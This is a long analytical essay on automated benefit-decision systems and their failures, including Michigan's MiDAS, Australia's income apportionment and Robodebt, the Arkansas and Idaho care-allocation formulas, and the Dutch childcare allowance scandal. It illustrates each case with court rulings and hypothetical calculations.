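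Quarterly totals normally hide less variation in income than annual totals do. But people claim unemployment benefit because their wages have just stopped, and unless the job ends on the last day of a quarter, that quarter's total covers weeks with and without work. The invented worker's situation is therefore ordinary. MiDAS was also harsher than Robodebt in response to the same kind of gap, since it treated the claimant as a suspected fraudster as well as a debtor.

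The agency's own review supports this part of the complaint. In 2017 it was re-examining about 28,000 fraud findings that staff had helped make between October 2013 and August 2015. It had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 6,872. In 72 per cent of these reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had "originally averaged wages over an entire quarter, which led to a fraud finding". That is about 4,950 cases, or roughly a third of those reviewed. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice.

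The 72 per cent excludes the more than 20,000 findings that the computer had made without staff, which the agency had reviewed the year before. A reversal also does not always mean that the claimant had reported correctly. The agency reversed an averaging case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and it found employers hard to persuade, so some of the claimants may have worked in weeks for which they claimed. But the reversals do show that in thousands of cases the agency had accused somebody of fraud without evidence of what they earned in the weeks in question.

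### Correct figures in the wrong month

In the United Kingdom, payroll data that matched the official test exactly still produced results that claimants challenged in court. Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, has monthly assessment periods and generally counts wages in the period when an employee receives them. *Johnson* (2020) concerned working mothers who received monthly salaries near the end of their assessment period. When payday fell on a weekend or public holiday, the employer paid early, so the system counted two salaries in one period and none in the next. The Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by making no provision for this.

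If the invented benefit is calculated monthly, a worker who earns 500 every month should receive 300 each time, or 600 over two months. If both salaries arrive in the same month, the worker receives 50 for that month and 500 for the month without pay, or 550 in total. The worker loses 50 because the free amount went unused in the month without pay. Averaging income over the two months would have prevented this loss, so spreading income can correct a mismatch as well as cause one.

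*Pantellerisco* (2021) was about a woman paid every four weeks. The UK caps the total benefits of many households but exempts those that earn more than a set monthly amount. Four weeks' pay is about 8 per cent less than a calendar month's pay. Someone who earns enough over the year to be exempt can therefore fall short of the monthly amount in eleven months and far exceed it in the twelfth, when two pay packets arrive. The Court of Appeal ruled for the government.

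An Australian with a false Robodebt might have been able to find old payslips and disprove it. The British claimants' records were accurate, so only a change to the rule could have helped them.

### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

Data can also cover the right month but measure something other than the applicant's income. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (US$23) a month to the country's poorest people. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that applicants had to have no income and no other grant. The agency checked this automatically against bank accounts and government databases, and often treated the result as final. One test for income was whether any deposit had reached the applicant's account, although the money could be a loan or belong to somebody else.

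A bank record shows that money arrived but usually not why. If an applicant's sister lends her 500 rand for rent, the bank accurately records a deposit, but the money is a loan she has to repay. People without wages are especially likely to live on such loans and gifts, so the test is least reliable for the people the grant is meant to reach. It also misses wages paid in cash, so it can accept someone with undeclared earnings while refusing someone who borrowed 500 rand.

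The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start of the programme to 5.6 million in 2022, out of a target group that the government estimated at about 18.3 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital application process. From April 2022 that process also accepted only online applications, so the fall does not measure the effect of the bank test alone. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for late August 2026.

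### Income apportionment in Australia

Australia had another problem with fortnights, which was much older than Robodebt and caused smaller errors. Many employers pay by the week, and their pay weeks rarely line up with the agency's benefit fortnights. Until December 2020, officials had to count wages in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. If a payslip covered days in two benefit fortnights, the agency split the pay between them in proportion to the days in each, a method it called income apportionment.

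The practice reached the country's highest court in the case of Matthew Chaplin, who had worked irregular shifts at a grocery store while receiving a youth benefit. On 14 August 2014, his employer paid him $473.55 for the week from Monday 4 to Sunday 10 August. One benefit fortnight ended on the Wednesday of that week. His payslip did not show which days he had worked, and his employer had not kept a record. The table shows how much of the $473.55 would count in each fortnight under three approaches.

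| Approach | Fortnight ending 6 August | Fortnight starting 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Apportionment by days | $202.95 | $270.60 |
| Date of receipt | $0 | $473.55 |
| Chaplin's argument | $0 | $0 |

In 2023 the government conceded that apportionment had been unlawful since at least 2003. It proposed to use the date of receipt whenever nobody could establish when a person had earned the money. Chaplin, who had mistakenly reported his after-tax pay instead of his pre-tax pay, argued that wages could not count at all if nobody could establish when they were earned. One judge in the lower court agreed, reasoning that the correct entitlement for a fortnight cannot change because documents have gone missing.

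In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court of Australia unanimously preferred the government's reading. The judges treated the benefit formula as instructions to an official to use the earliest event (earning or receipt) that the evidence can establish. They gave some weight to the official duty to run benefits promptly and cost-efficiently, which counts against requiring extensive inquiries. Chaplin's debt was originally $911.98 under apportionment and is $806.16 by date of receipt.

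Rudge and O'Donovan (2026) argued against this outcome before the ruling, in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*. They point out that Chaplin had no duty to record his working days, and that the agency could have demanded the records at the time but did not raise the debt until five years later. This is a strong objection on grounds of fairness, but the practical difference between the government's two methods is small. When officials recalculated a sample of debts by date of receipt, the total fell by about 7 per cent. The sample is limited because officials could recalculate only a small proportion of the cases, according to *Miscalculation*, a briefing from the Parliament of Australia's library. The 7 per cent is also a difference between two approximations, since nobody knows when most of these people earned their pay.

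Even so, the contrast with Amato, whose alleged debt shrank from $2,924.28 to $1.48, reflects the length of the period over which income is spread. Apportioning a weekly payslip can misplace wages by a few days, while averaging a tax year can move them by many months, into a time when the person had no job.

Small errors can still add up when an agency repeats them for three decades. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and owed by about 3 million people. Rudge and O'Donovan cite a narrower official estimate of up to 1.7 million people and $2.9 billion for the years after September 2003.

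The Parliament of Australia settled most of this in December 2025, while Chaplin's appeal was pending. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* made the past use of apportionment valid and expressly excluded Robodebt's averaging. For new calculations about the years before December 2020, it sets an order of preference. Officials must use the fortnight in which the person earned the money if their information identifies it. Failing that, they apportion by days if they know the pay period, and they use the date of receipt only as a last resort. Officials would therefore split a week like Chaplin's into $202.95 and $270.60 again. The new wording is clearer for an official or a programmer than the old because it specifies what to do when a fact is missing.

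After the ruling, Lye (2026), the head of the social services department, confirmed that people with affected debts can apply for a one-off payment of up to $600 for each eligible debt. Rudge and O'Donovan put the range at $200 to $600 and call it inadequate for most debts. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the median affected debt, which the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* gives as $330. If the typical error was near 7 per cent, it came to about $23 on a debt of that size. The criticism is more convincing for people with unusually large errors and for those with criminal convictions. Prosecutors have identified 159 people prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts involved apportionment, and the Act contains no procedure for re-examining their cases.

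Since December 2020, officials have been able to count wages when a person receives them, which suits payroll data because a payslip normally shows the payment date. Universal Credit uses much the same rule, and the claimants in *Johnson* lost money under it whenever two paydays fell in one assessment period. A legislature that changes the legal test to fit the available data must therefore still make rules for early and double payments.

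### The case for averaging

The government made three main arguments for averaging. It was cheaper, because a computer could compare tax and benefit records for hundreds of thousands of people, while an investigator had to collect payslips for each one. Officials had also spread wages across fortnights in some form since the early 1990s. And claimants could correct the result, because the agency invited them to explain the difference between the records before it raised a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating consistently with the law.

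The High Court's reasoning in *Chaplin* partly supports the government on cost. It makes little sense to spend hundreds of dollars finding out whether a casual worker did a shift on a Wednesday or a Thursday, and an agency can waive the smallest debts instead. The 2025 reform raised the limit for these waivers from $200 to $250. But saving money by approximating income is reasonable only if the approximation is close, and Robodebt used a year's total to decide what somebody had earned in a fortnight.

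The long history of apportionment is a weak precedent for the same reason. According to an Australian Senate committee chapter, the government maintained that officials had adopted apportionment in good faith and thought it fairly reflected a person's means. Dividing a weekly payslip by seven often does reflect them fairly. But in November 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers advised the social services department that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", LSJ, a legal magazine, reports, citing the royal commission's report.

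The Ombudsman's conclusion is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled the social services department in 2015, while staff were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The Commission cleared four other people and did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it lacked sufficient admissible evidence. The proposal that Cabinet's budget committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

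Correcting an error depended on a letter reaching a claimant who still had payslips from years earlier, which moved the work of proof from the agency to the claimant. Amato had left the address on file in 2014 and learned of her debt only in January 2019, when her accountant told her that the government had taken her refund. The agency could have used averaging to choose which cases to examine and then asked employers for fortnightly figures before it demanded any money. When it finally asked Amato's employer, it had an answer within a week.

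## Assessment scores that sort people into levels of care

No record shows how many hours of help a person needs each week if they cannot get out of bed alone, so a home care programme has to rely on somebody's assessment. In Arkansas, nurses used that assessment to decide each person's hours until January 2016, when the state began using a formula to set them.

### From a nurse's visit to weekly hours

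ARChoices pays aides to help people wash, dress and eat at home. Its members are disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. The state put the average cost of the programme's own services at $8,504 a person, against $47,580 for nursing home services. These figures come from *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide for beneficiaries by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the nonprofit law firm that sued the state.

Before 2013, a nurse visited each person, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care to provide. The practical maximum was 48 hours a week in the programme for older people and 56 in the one for younger adults. In 2013 the nurses began to use a computer questionnaire called ArPath, but they still chose the hours themselves. ArPath had 286 questions, according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021).

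From 2016 the nurse only supplied the answers. The nurse scored activities such as eating or getting on and off the toilet from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), where 3 meant limited assistance and 4 extensive assistance. Other questions covered diagnoses, treatments and recent symptoms such as fever or weight loss. Only about 60 of the items affected the hours. The Resource Utilization Groups method applied 16 printed pages of branching rules to those items and sorted each person into one of 23 tiers.

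Each tier carried a fixed number of weekly hours. The highest was 81, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016, and in November only 158 people were in the 46-hour tier. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2018 that most recipients were limited to fewer than 40 hours. People who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to help them breathe, could get more.

### How one answer can remove fourteen hours

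A much shorter set of rules, invented for illustration, works the same way. It uses scores for four activities: moving in bed, getting on and off the toilet, using the toilet, and eating.

1. Anyone on a ventilator gets 60 hours a week.
2. Anyone else gets 42 hours if they have a listed diagnosis and score 4 or more in at least three activities.
3. Everyone who remains gets 28 hours if they score 4 or more in at least two activities, and 16 hours if they do not.

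Marta has multiple sclerosis, which is a listed diagnosis. She scores 4 in the first three activities and 2 in eating, so she gets 42 hours. The table shows how many hours she would get if one item in her record changed. For comparison, the last column shows her hours under a rule with no tiers, which gives three hours for every point in her total score.

| Marta's record | Hours under the branching rules | Hours at three per point |
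|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 42 | 42 |
| Getting on and off the toilet scored 3 instead of 4 | 28 | 39 |
| Diagnosis missing | 28 | 42 |
| Eating scored 6 instead of 2 | 42 | 54 |

Scoring one point lower on one question would reduce Marta's help by two hours a day, or 728 hours over a year, and a nurse who came on one of her better days might choose that lower score. If she became unable to feed herself, she would get no extra help, because she already meets the condition for 42 hours and no rule takes account of how far she exceeds it.

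Every boundary between tiers is therefore a benefit cliff. A formula with 23 tiers can have smaller drops than this one, but it also has more boundaries, so more people are close to a boundary. The Guardian reported that in Arkansas a single point, such as one for a fever in the previous three days, could make a huge difference to a person's hours of care for the whole year. Robodebt had a similar mismatch of periods. In Arkansas, a few days' illness could affect a year of care.

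### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the method, told The Guardian that it divides up whatever care the state is willing to fund and does not calculate how many hours a person needs. "We're not saying that the size of the pie is correct," he said.

The arithmetic of such a division is simple. Give each tier a weight, *w*, for how much care its members use compared with members of other tiers. If the state funds *H* hours a week in total, then

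hours for one person = *H* × *w* / (the sum of everyone's weights)

A hypothetical programme has 50 people at weight 1, 30 at weight 2 and 20 at weight 3, so the weights add up to 170. If it has 3,400 hours to share, people in the three tiers get 20, 40 and 60 hours each. If the legislature cuts the total to 2,550, they get 15, 30 and 45, even though their needs, assessments and weights haven't changed. The weights can be correct that one person needs twice as much care as another, and both people can still get too little.

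Arkansas chose the hours for each tier itself, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. As a result, nobody could check whether 32 hours, for example, reflected what people in that tier needed or what the state could afford.

Even with a generous budget, a tier reflects average need. Two people with the same scores get the same hours, although one lives with a daughter who cooks and the other lives alone. Fries also began this work with nursing homes, where staff are in the building all night. A resident who needs two minutes of help at 3 a.m. uses two minutes of staff time, but at home the same person may need an aide to stay for hours to provide that help. Measured staff time is a reasonable basis for paying a nursing home, because its gains on some residents can offset its losses on others, but a person at home who gets too few hours can't use the hours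 someone else doesn't need.

### Who lost hours

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, used the programme to pay his parents for 56 hours of care a week. Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, received 46 hours. Assessments in February 2016 cut Ledgerwood's hours to 32 and Jacobs's to 35, according to Davis in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. These were reductions of 43 and 24 per cent.

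Both appealed, which put the cuts on hold. Ledgerwood won in June because the state had not adequately explained the reduction, and in October a federal judge ruled for Jacobs on the same ground. She died eleven days later, aged 90. Neither decision settled whether 32 or 35 hours would have been enough.

Ledgerwood and six others then brought the state lawsuit that eventually stopped the formula. They alleged that their hours had been cut by an average of 43 per cent, according to a summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, in which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting those hours. The Guardian quotes a ruling by the same court that people in the programme had "gone without bathing" and missed treatments for lack of care.

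About 100 people went to Legal Aid within a year. Most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20 to 60 per cent of those hours. These clients are a selected group, since people whose hours rose had no reason to seek legal help. People who started with the most hours also had the most to lose under a formula that kept most recipients below 40.

The department's review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said that a substantial share had gained hours, but the department gave Legal Aid no data on the size of the cuts or increases. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the cases, later said in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* that the formula had cut most recipients' care from about eight hours a day to about five. This description fits his clients better than the whole programme,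 because eight hours a day was the old maximum for younger adults. It seems clear that many severely disabled people lost much of their care, but it is not clear whether the programme as a whole became less fair.

### The diabetes and cerebral palsy errors

At Jacobs's trial in October 2016, Fries worked out Jacobs's tier from her answers and got a different result from the one the department's software gave. The state's lawyers conceded that somebody had used the wrong calculation. The vendor that programmed the formula had installed a version that left out diabetes. Fries later told the state in a report that the omission had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, which would be roughly 1,500 people in a programme of 8,000. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

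The cerebral palsy mistake was clearly a programming error, and the vendor accepted responsibility for it. The diabetes question is less clear. Fries denied that leaving the condition out was an error, since New York used the same version and he thought the other version was only a slightly better match for Arkansas. So both versions were defensible, and the vendor had apparently picked one without anyone at the department knowing there was a choice.

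A nurse could not have caught either problem by rechecking the answers. In the missing-diagnosis row of Marta's table, her nurse may have recorded the diagnosis correctly, but Marta still gets 28 hours if the software doesn't count it. The head of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Running a few dozen known cases through the software before launch would probably have revealed the cerebral palsy mistake.

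It did not come to light through appeals either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that, according to a state legislator, nine of the 281 people who appealed over two years had won. A lawyer from Disability Rights Arkansas, an advocacy group, explained that a person could win only by showing that the notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded an answer incorrectly. Doctors and nurses had testified that someone would probably die without more hours, and the person still lost. If the answers were correct, evidence of need was irrelevant because the tier alone determined the hours.

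### The state's case for a formula

Officials argued that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and arbitrary choices. Beneficiaries replied that there was no evidence of this in Arkansas. The concern is still plausible, given how widely disability examiners in the same office differ in their decisions. According to Arkansas DHS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid had also approved the merged programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

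The merger cleared a waiting list of 554, which helped people who had been getting no care. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement* attributed an extra $1.3 million in annual state spending to those people and to expected growth, so the cuts did not necessarily pay for their care.

Courts also left most of the formula's substance intact. In July 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas declined in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) to stop the state from using ArPath. In the final judgment, *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the judge found for the state on Jacobs's claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning criteria that people can find out in advance.

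The department lost the state case in May 2018 because of how it had adopted the formula. Its written findings on the 2016 rule explained the merger and a higher payment rate for care providers, but did not mention a new way of setting hours. A passage on personal care in the Arkansas Administrative Code's *Rule 016.06.15-021* leaves "final decisions" about the services in a care plan to the nurse, so a reader would have been unlikely to guess that nurses were about to lose their say over the hours.

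### The dispute over nurse discretion

After the ruling, Legal Aid argued that nurses could set the hours again. The department asked the federal agency, and in June 2018 George Failla, an official there, replied by email that the agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". This meant nurses could not set the hours. De Liban called the state's inquiry short and slanted. He said federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and pointed out that nurses had used ArPath together with their own discretion before 2016.

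De Liban may have been right about the regulations, but the federal government paid about 70 per cent of the programme's costs and could withhold the money. The department therefore stopped allocating hours to new people and reassessing existing ones. Between mid-June and the end of August, unprocessed applications rose from 870 to 1,869 and overdue reassessments from 1,360 to 2,411.

The department had tried to avoid this with an emergency rule in May, but the judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The state's supreme court later overturned the contempt finding. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, noting that the department had not shown that it asked the federal agency about other methods before issuing the emergency rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court*.

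The court order protected people who already had hours, but the delay it caused harmed people who were still waiting for theirs. Mark White, a deputy director at the department, told legislators that in "several instances" people waiting for hours had gone into institutions. But De Liban knew of two people who had gone into institutions because the formula had cut their care.

Both sides argued as if the state had to choose between the formula and the nurse's judgment. Fries himself recommended phasing in any cuts and letting staff adjust the results to some extent. In the email, Failla rejected professional discretion as the method for allocating hours, but did not obviously rule out a formula that staff had limited power to depart from, with a written reason each time. That power would work like a hardship clause, and staff would then have given some weight to a doctor's evidence that a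 patient was in danger.

### What replaced the formula

Arkansas introduced a new system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had defeated the old formula, describes the new one as less complex but still algorithmic. The new system classed 30 per cent of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their services immediately, before they could appeal.

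The 30 per cent figure doesn't show how many of these people qualified, but Legal Aid's cases suggest that the number was not small. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices Update* (2020) reported more than 85 calls in nine months, mostly from people about to lose their services. Legal Aid had largely succeeded in getting them new assessments, which found them eligible. These callers are again a selected group, but when a second assessment soon after the first puts somebody back in the programme, the likeliest explanation is that the first was wrong.

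The replacement was worse than the original for these people, because being classed as ineligible takes away all of a person's hours, not just some of them as dropping a tier does. In August 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people over improper cuts and terminations, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

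The state still sorts people into tiers by algorithm. In a manual for its later assessments, the Arkansas Department of Human Services (2024) argues that an algorithm eliminates the interviewer's bias because it gives the same result each time. It does remove one source of bias, but the interviewer still chooses the answers. Consistent results can also be wrong, as they were with the software that mishandled cerebral palsy.

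### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho used software to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman in 2011–12, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments. Because the software had no tiers, one wrong answer changed a budget only by that answer's amount.

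Despite that design, the tool failed because the data behind it were poor. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the state could use only 733 of its original 3,512 records, about a fifth. (The court's figure of 66 per cent unused seems to exclude some 1,300 records that the state discarded at the start.) Idaho argued that the remaining sample was still large enough. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were also unknown ones and that quality control was poor. The tool also depended on scores that assessors copied by hand from one form to another, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

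Idaho itself estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants, several hundred people, too little. The state argued that the average participant spent less than their budget, but the judge replied that "averages do not negate specifics", since some people's budgets were still too small. Staff used to review budgets on request and raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed, until the state abolished the reviews. People who asked for a review presumably had the strongest cases, so this figure is weak evidence about the other budgets, but it does show that the reviews had been correcting many errors.

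The Idaho ruling went further than those in Arkansas. The judge held that the tool's unreliability itself deprived people of benefits arbitrarily and so violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. A settlement later in 2016 required the state to develop a new system, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. In November 2025, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page from the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, still reported that the state had not introduced a fair system.

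## Small shortfalls that cost the whole benefit

For about ten years, Dutch parents who could prove all but a few hundred euros of a year's childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance, even when the tax authority's data were correct.

### How a gap of 500 became a debt of 8,000

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of the cost of registered childcare, with a larger share for parents on low incomes. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later. Parents pay the rest, which Dutch officials call the personal contribution.

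Noor, a hypothetical parent, has childcare costs of 10,000 in a year. The allowance covers 80 per cent, so she receives 8,000 and has to pay the other 2,000 herself. She can later prove payments of only 9,500, perhaps because she missed an invoice. Under a proportional rule, her allowance would be 80 per cent of 9,500, or 7,600, and she would repay 400. The tax authority would instead have set her allowance at zero and reclaimed all 8,000, even though the money had gone to the childcare provider.

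Write *C* for the full cost, *g* for the part a parent cannot prove, and *r* for the share that the allowance covers. A proportional rule takes back *r* × *g*, and the all-or-nothing rule takes back *r* × *C*, so

all-or-nothing loss / proportional loss = *C* / *g*

For Noor this ratio is 20. If she had proved all but 100 of her costs, it would have been 100. The penalty was therefore harshest, relative to the fault, for parents who had almost complied. The share *r* does not affect the ratio, but a larger share increases the debt. Poorer parents had a larger share covered, so they generally faced the largest demands.

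### What the statute said and what the courts added

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of the first parliamentary inquiry into the affair, includes a paper on the case law by the legal scholar S.E. Zijlstra. Zijlstra divides the all-or-nothing approach into seven elements, and the table shows where each one comes from.

| Element | Origin |
|---|---|
| The parent must prove the childcare costs and their amount | Statute |
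| The authority may reclaim the advance if papers are missing, wrong or incomplete | Statute |
| Even a very minor fault is enough for a review | Case law |
| The parent owes the reclaimed sum in full | Statute |
| The authority must reclaim | Courts' reading of the statute |
| The reclaim covers the whole advance, and the authority may not reduce it to what is proportionate | Courts' reading of the statute |
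| The courts may not weigh proportion either | Consequence of the previous element |

The courts' reading came from the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. In July 2011 it held that a childcare agreement was invalid because it omitted the hourly price, the number of hours a year and the duration, so the parent had no right to any allowance from the date the agreement began. In 2013 it ruled that a parent who had just paid the personal contributions for 2008 and 2009 had paid too late, and left the allowance for both years at zero. The authority and the courts also required the parent, the childminder and the agency to sign the agreement, although the statute did not require signatures.

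The court set out its reasoning most fully in a ruling of 8 June 2016. Dutch administrative law has a general principle that a decision may not harm a citizen out of proportion to its purpose. The court held that the benefit statutes left no room to apply this principle, so the authority could not consider costs that a parent had demonstrably paid. The only exception was for rounding differences.

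The statute requires a parent to repay the reclaimed amount "in its entirety", but it doesn't specify how large that amount is. If the authority had recalculated Noor's allowance as 7,600, she would have owed the full 400. She owed 8,000 because the authority first set her entitlement at zero, although the childcare statute said only that the allowance depended on the parent's means and the costs of childcare.

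In 2009, the authority was investigating De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency that offered "free" care for which parents paid little or nothing themselves. The State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, advised the milder course of setting a lower allowance and assessing each case individually, but added that a strict reading was also arguable. The authority chose the strict reading and sought the courts' approval for it without asking ministers to decide.

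### The case for the strict rule

The tax authority justified its position to the Council of State mainly on grounds of deterrence. It argued that if overstating costs led only to a correction, parents might do it in the hope of not being checked.

The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a parent with Noor's true costs of 10,000 claims for 11,000 and gets an extra 800, and that the chance of a check is *p*. Under a proportional rule, a parent who is caught only gives back the 800, so the expected gain is 800 × (1 − *p*), which is positive unless every claim is checked. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who is caught also loses the 8,000 that was properly due, and the expected gain becomes

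800 × (1 − *p*) − 8,000 × *p* = 800 − 8,800 × *p*

This is negative once the authority checks more than one claim in eleven.

But the calculation assumes that the parent overstated the costs on purpose. A parent who had only lost a receipt faced the same loss, whereas the authority could have fined only parents who meant to deceive. The rule also stopped deterring parents after their first fault. If Noor could not pay an invoice in March, she would have to repay 8,000 whether she paid the other invoices or not. That weakened the authority's argument that proportional awards would make parents less likely to pay their contributions.

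The authority also objected to a tolerance margin, such as accepting any parent who could prove 95 per cent of the costs. It called any such percentage arbitrary and expected parents to adjust their behaviour to it. Both objections have some merit, because a 95 per cent margin would only have moved the benefit cliff, but they don't apply to a proportional reduction, which has no cliff.

The authority also imposed strict requirements for payments and contracts because they made it easier to settle each year's allowances soon after the year ended. The same concern for efficiency had shaped the statute. In 2004 the Council of State's advisory department recommended a hardship clause, but the cabinet refused, in effect because an organisation paying so many benefits had to run like a machine. Members of parliament proposed an amendment to add such a clause, but it never came to a vote.

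### Whole groups under suspicion

The rule did the most damage when the authority checked parents in groups. In 2013 it set up a team to pursue childcare providers and intermediaries suspected of organising fraud. If the team suspected a provider, the authority could stop the allowances of all the provider's customers and demand their papers before investigating any of them individually.

Managers knew that this would catch innocent people. In 2015, senior officials listed an action point to involve politicians in the "dilemma" of a group that was 80 per cent wrong and 20 per cent correct. Nobody had measured that split. The item later disappeared from the list, and there is no evidence that ministers discussed it.

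A strict paper check can seem to confirm such a guess. Suppose officials ask each parent for a contract, twelve invoices and twelve proofs of payment, and that an honest parent has a 98 per cent chance of having each document in order. If faults are independent, the chance that all 25 are in order is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 per cent. About four in ten honest parents would fail the check and lose the whole benefit. An official who counted every failure as fraud would conclude that the provider's customers were a suspicious group.

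Something like this seems to have happened in the CAF 11 case. Investigators consulted the fiscal police and the prosecution service and found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the authority kept treating the organisation's customers as potential fraudsters. In March 2017 the Council of State found that the authority had broken the law by stopping one parent's payments mid-year. The Council let her keep the allowance for the months she had paid for, but insisted that it was not applying the principle of proportion.

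In another project, in late 2013, the social affairs ministry planned to drive poor childminding agencies out of business, partly by having the tax authority stop the allowances of parents with errors in their records so that the agencies would lose their income. In the proposal, officials called these people "parents committing fraud". They also wrote that the contracts or timesheets of most agencies contained inaccuracies, so they had reason to expect that errors would be common among honest parents too.

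### How a label enlarged the loss

A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan. The authority set monthly payments for 24 months based on what the parent could afford. It then stopped actively collecting the remaining debt, but for three more years it could deduct money owed from tax refunds and back payments of benefits. If Noor could afford 50 a month, she would pay 1,200 over the two years, and most or all of the other 6,800 might never be collected.

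She lost this option if the authority decided that her debt was due to malice or gross negligence. Malice meant acting knowingly, but gross negligence included serious carelessness, so it did not require fraud. After a finding of either, she had to repay all 8,000 in 24 equal instalments of about 333, and if she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home. The finding could also shut her out of debt counselling.

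The size of the debt helped determine who got the label. *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the central government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, reconstructed the debt limits that tax staff used. Normally, a debt below the limit qualified for a personal plan, and a debt above it led to an assessment of blame. The table applies the main limits to Noor's debt of 8,000 for one year.

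| Date of the decision | Limit for childcare debts | Result for a debt of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 4 February 2016 | €1,500 | Staff assess blame |
| 5 to 9 February 2016 | €5,000 | Staff assess blame |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | €3,000 | Label without any assessment |
| 23 February 2016 to 7 November 2019 | €10,000 | Personal plan |

Noor's treatment therefore depended on the date, while a debt of €400 would normally have qualified for a personal plan throughout. The all-or-nothing rule enlarged a parent's debt, and the larger debt could then count against the parent. Staff used the limits to keep the workload manageable. None of the limits came from the statute, and the auditors found no record that anyone had checked them against the law. The auditors also found labels on some debts below €1,500.

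The automatic labels began with a backlog. Belastingdienst's *Versnellingsmaatregelen TG-304* (2016), a memo from the tax authority's collection centre dated 9 February, counted about 7,000 requests for personal plans. It proposed that staff stop investigating why debts arose and label every childcare debt above €3,000 a year, except those of customers of two named providers. Every letter would include the same paragraph, which blamed the debt on gross carelessness and told the parent that they could have foreseen it because they had not reported changes in time. The memo predicted that output would triple and that more people would object, and it proposed milder wording because of the expected objections.

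The practice lasted 13 days. About 990 people received the label in that time, and staff recorded no substantive reason for some 920 of them, according to Auditdienst Rijk. The 990 were only 3 or 4 per cent of the 25,000 to 35,000 people labelled between 2012 and 2019, so a large debt usually led to an assessment and did not trigger the label by itself.

The authority could also rarely justify the labels it applied. The government later checked a random sample and found 94 per cent of them unjustified by present-day criteria. That figure includes cases where staff had failed to record a reason or to tell the parent what it was, so it doesn't show that 94 per cent of these parents were blameless. Parents were often labelled for being late in reporting that childcare had stopped.

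A debt was weak evidence of blame, because reclaims are a normal part of a system that pays in advance based on estimates. Belastingdienst's *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS) (TG304)* (2017), the instruction for staff who assigned the label, notes that about a third of recipients had to repay some or all of their benefits.

### Michigan's fourfold penalty

When Michigan found fraud, the law required the person to repay the benefits plus interest and a penalty of four times their value. In *Automated Stategraft*, Rachael Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, describes a client, a disabled veteran, who had received $8,946 in benefits and faced a further $43,846 in penalties. The penalties were nearly five times the benefits, and Kohl does not explain why they exceeded the statutory rate.

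The legislature later cut the penalty to 100 per cent. For the hypothetical worker whose quarterly wages MiDAS spread over weeks of unemployment, this would reduce the bill from 10,500 to 4,200. The worker would still be billed for something that never happened, because a lower penalty does not make the accusation more accurate.

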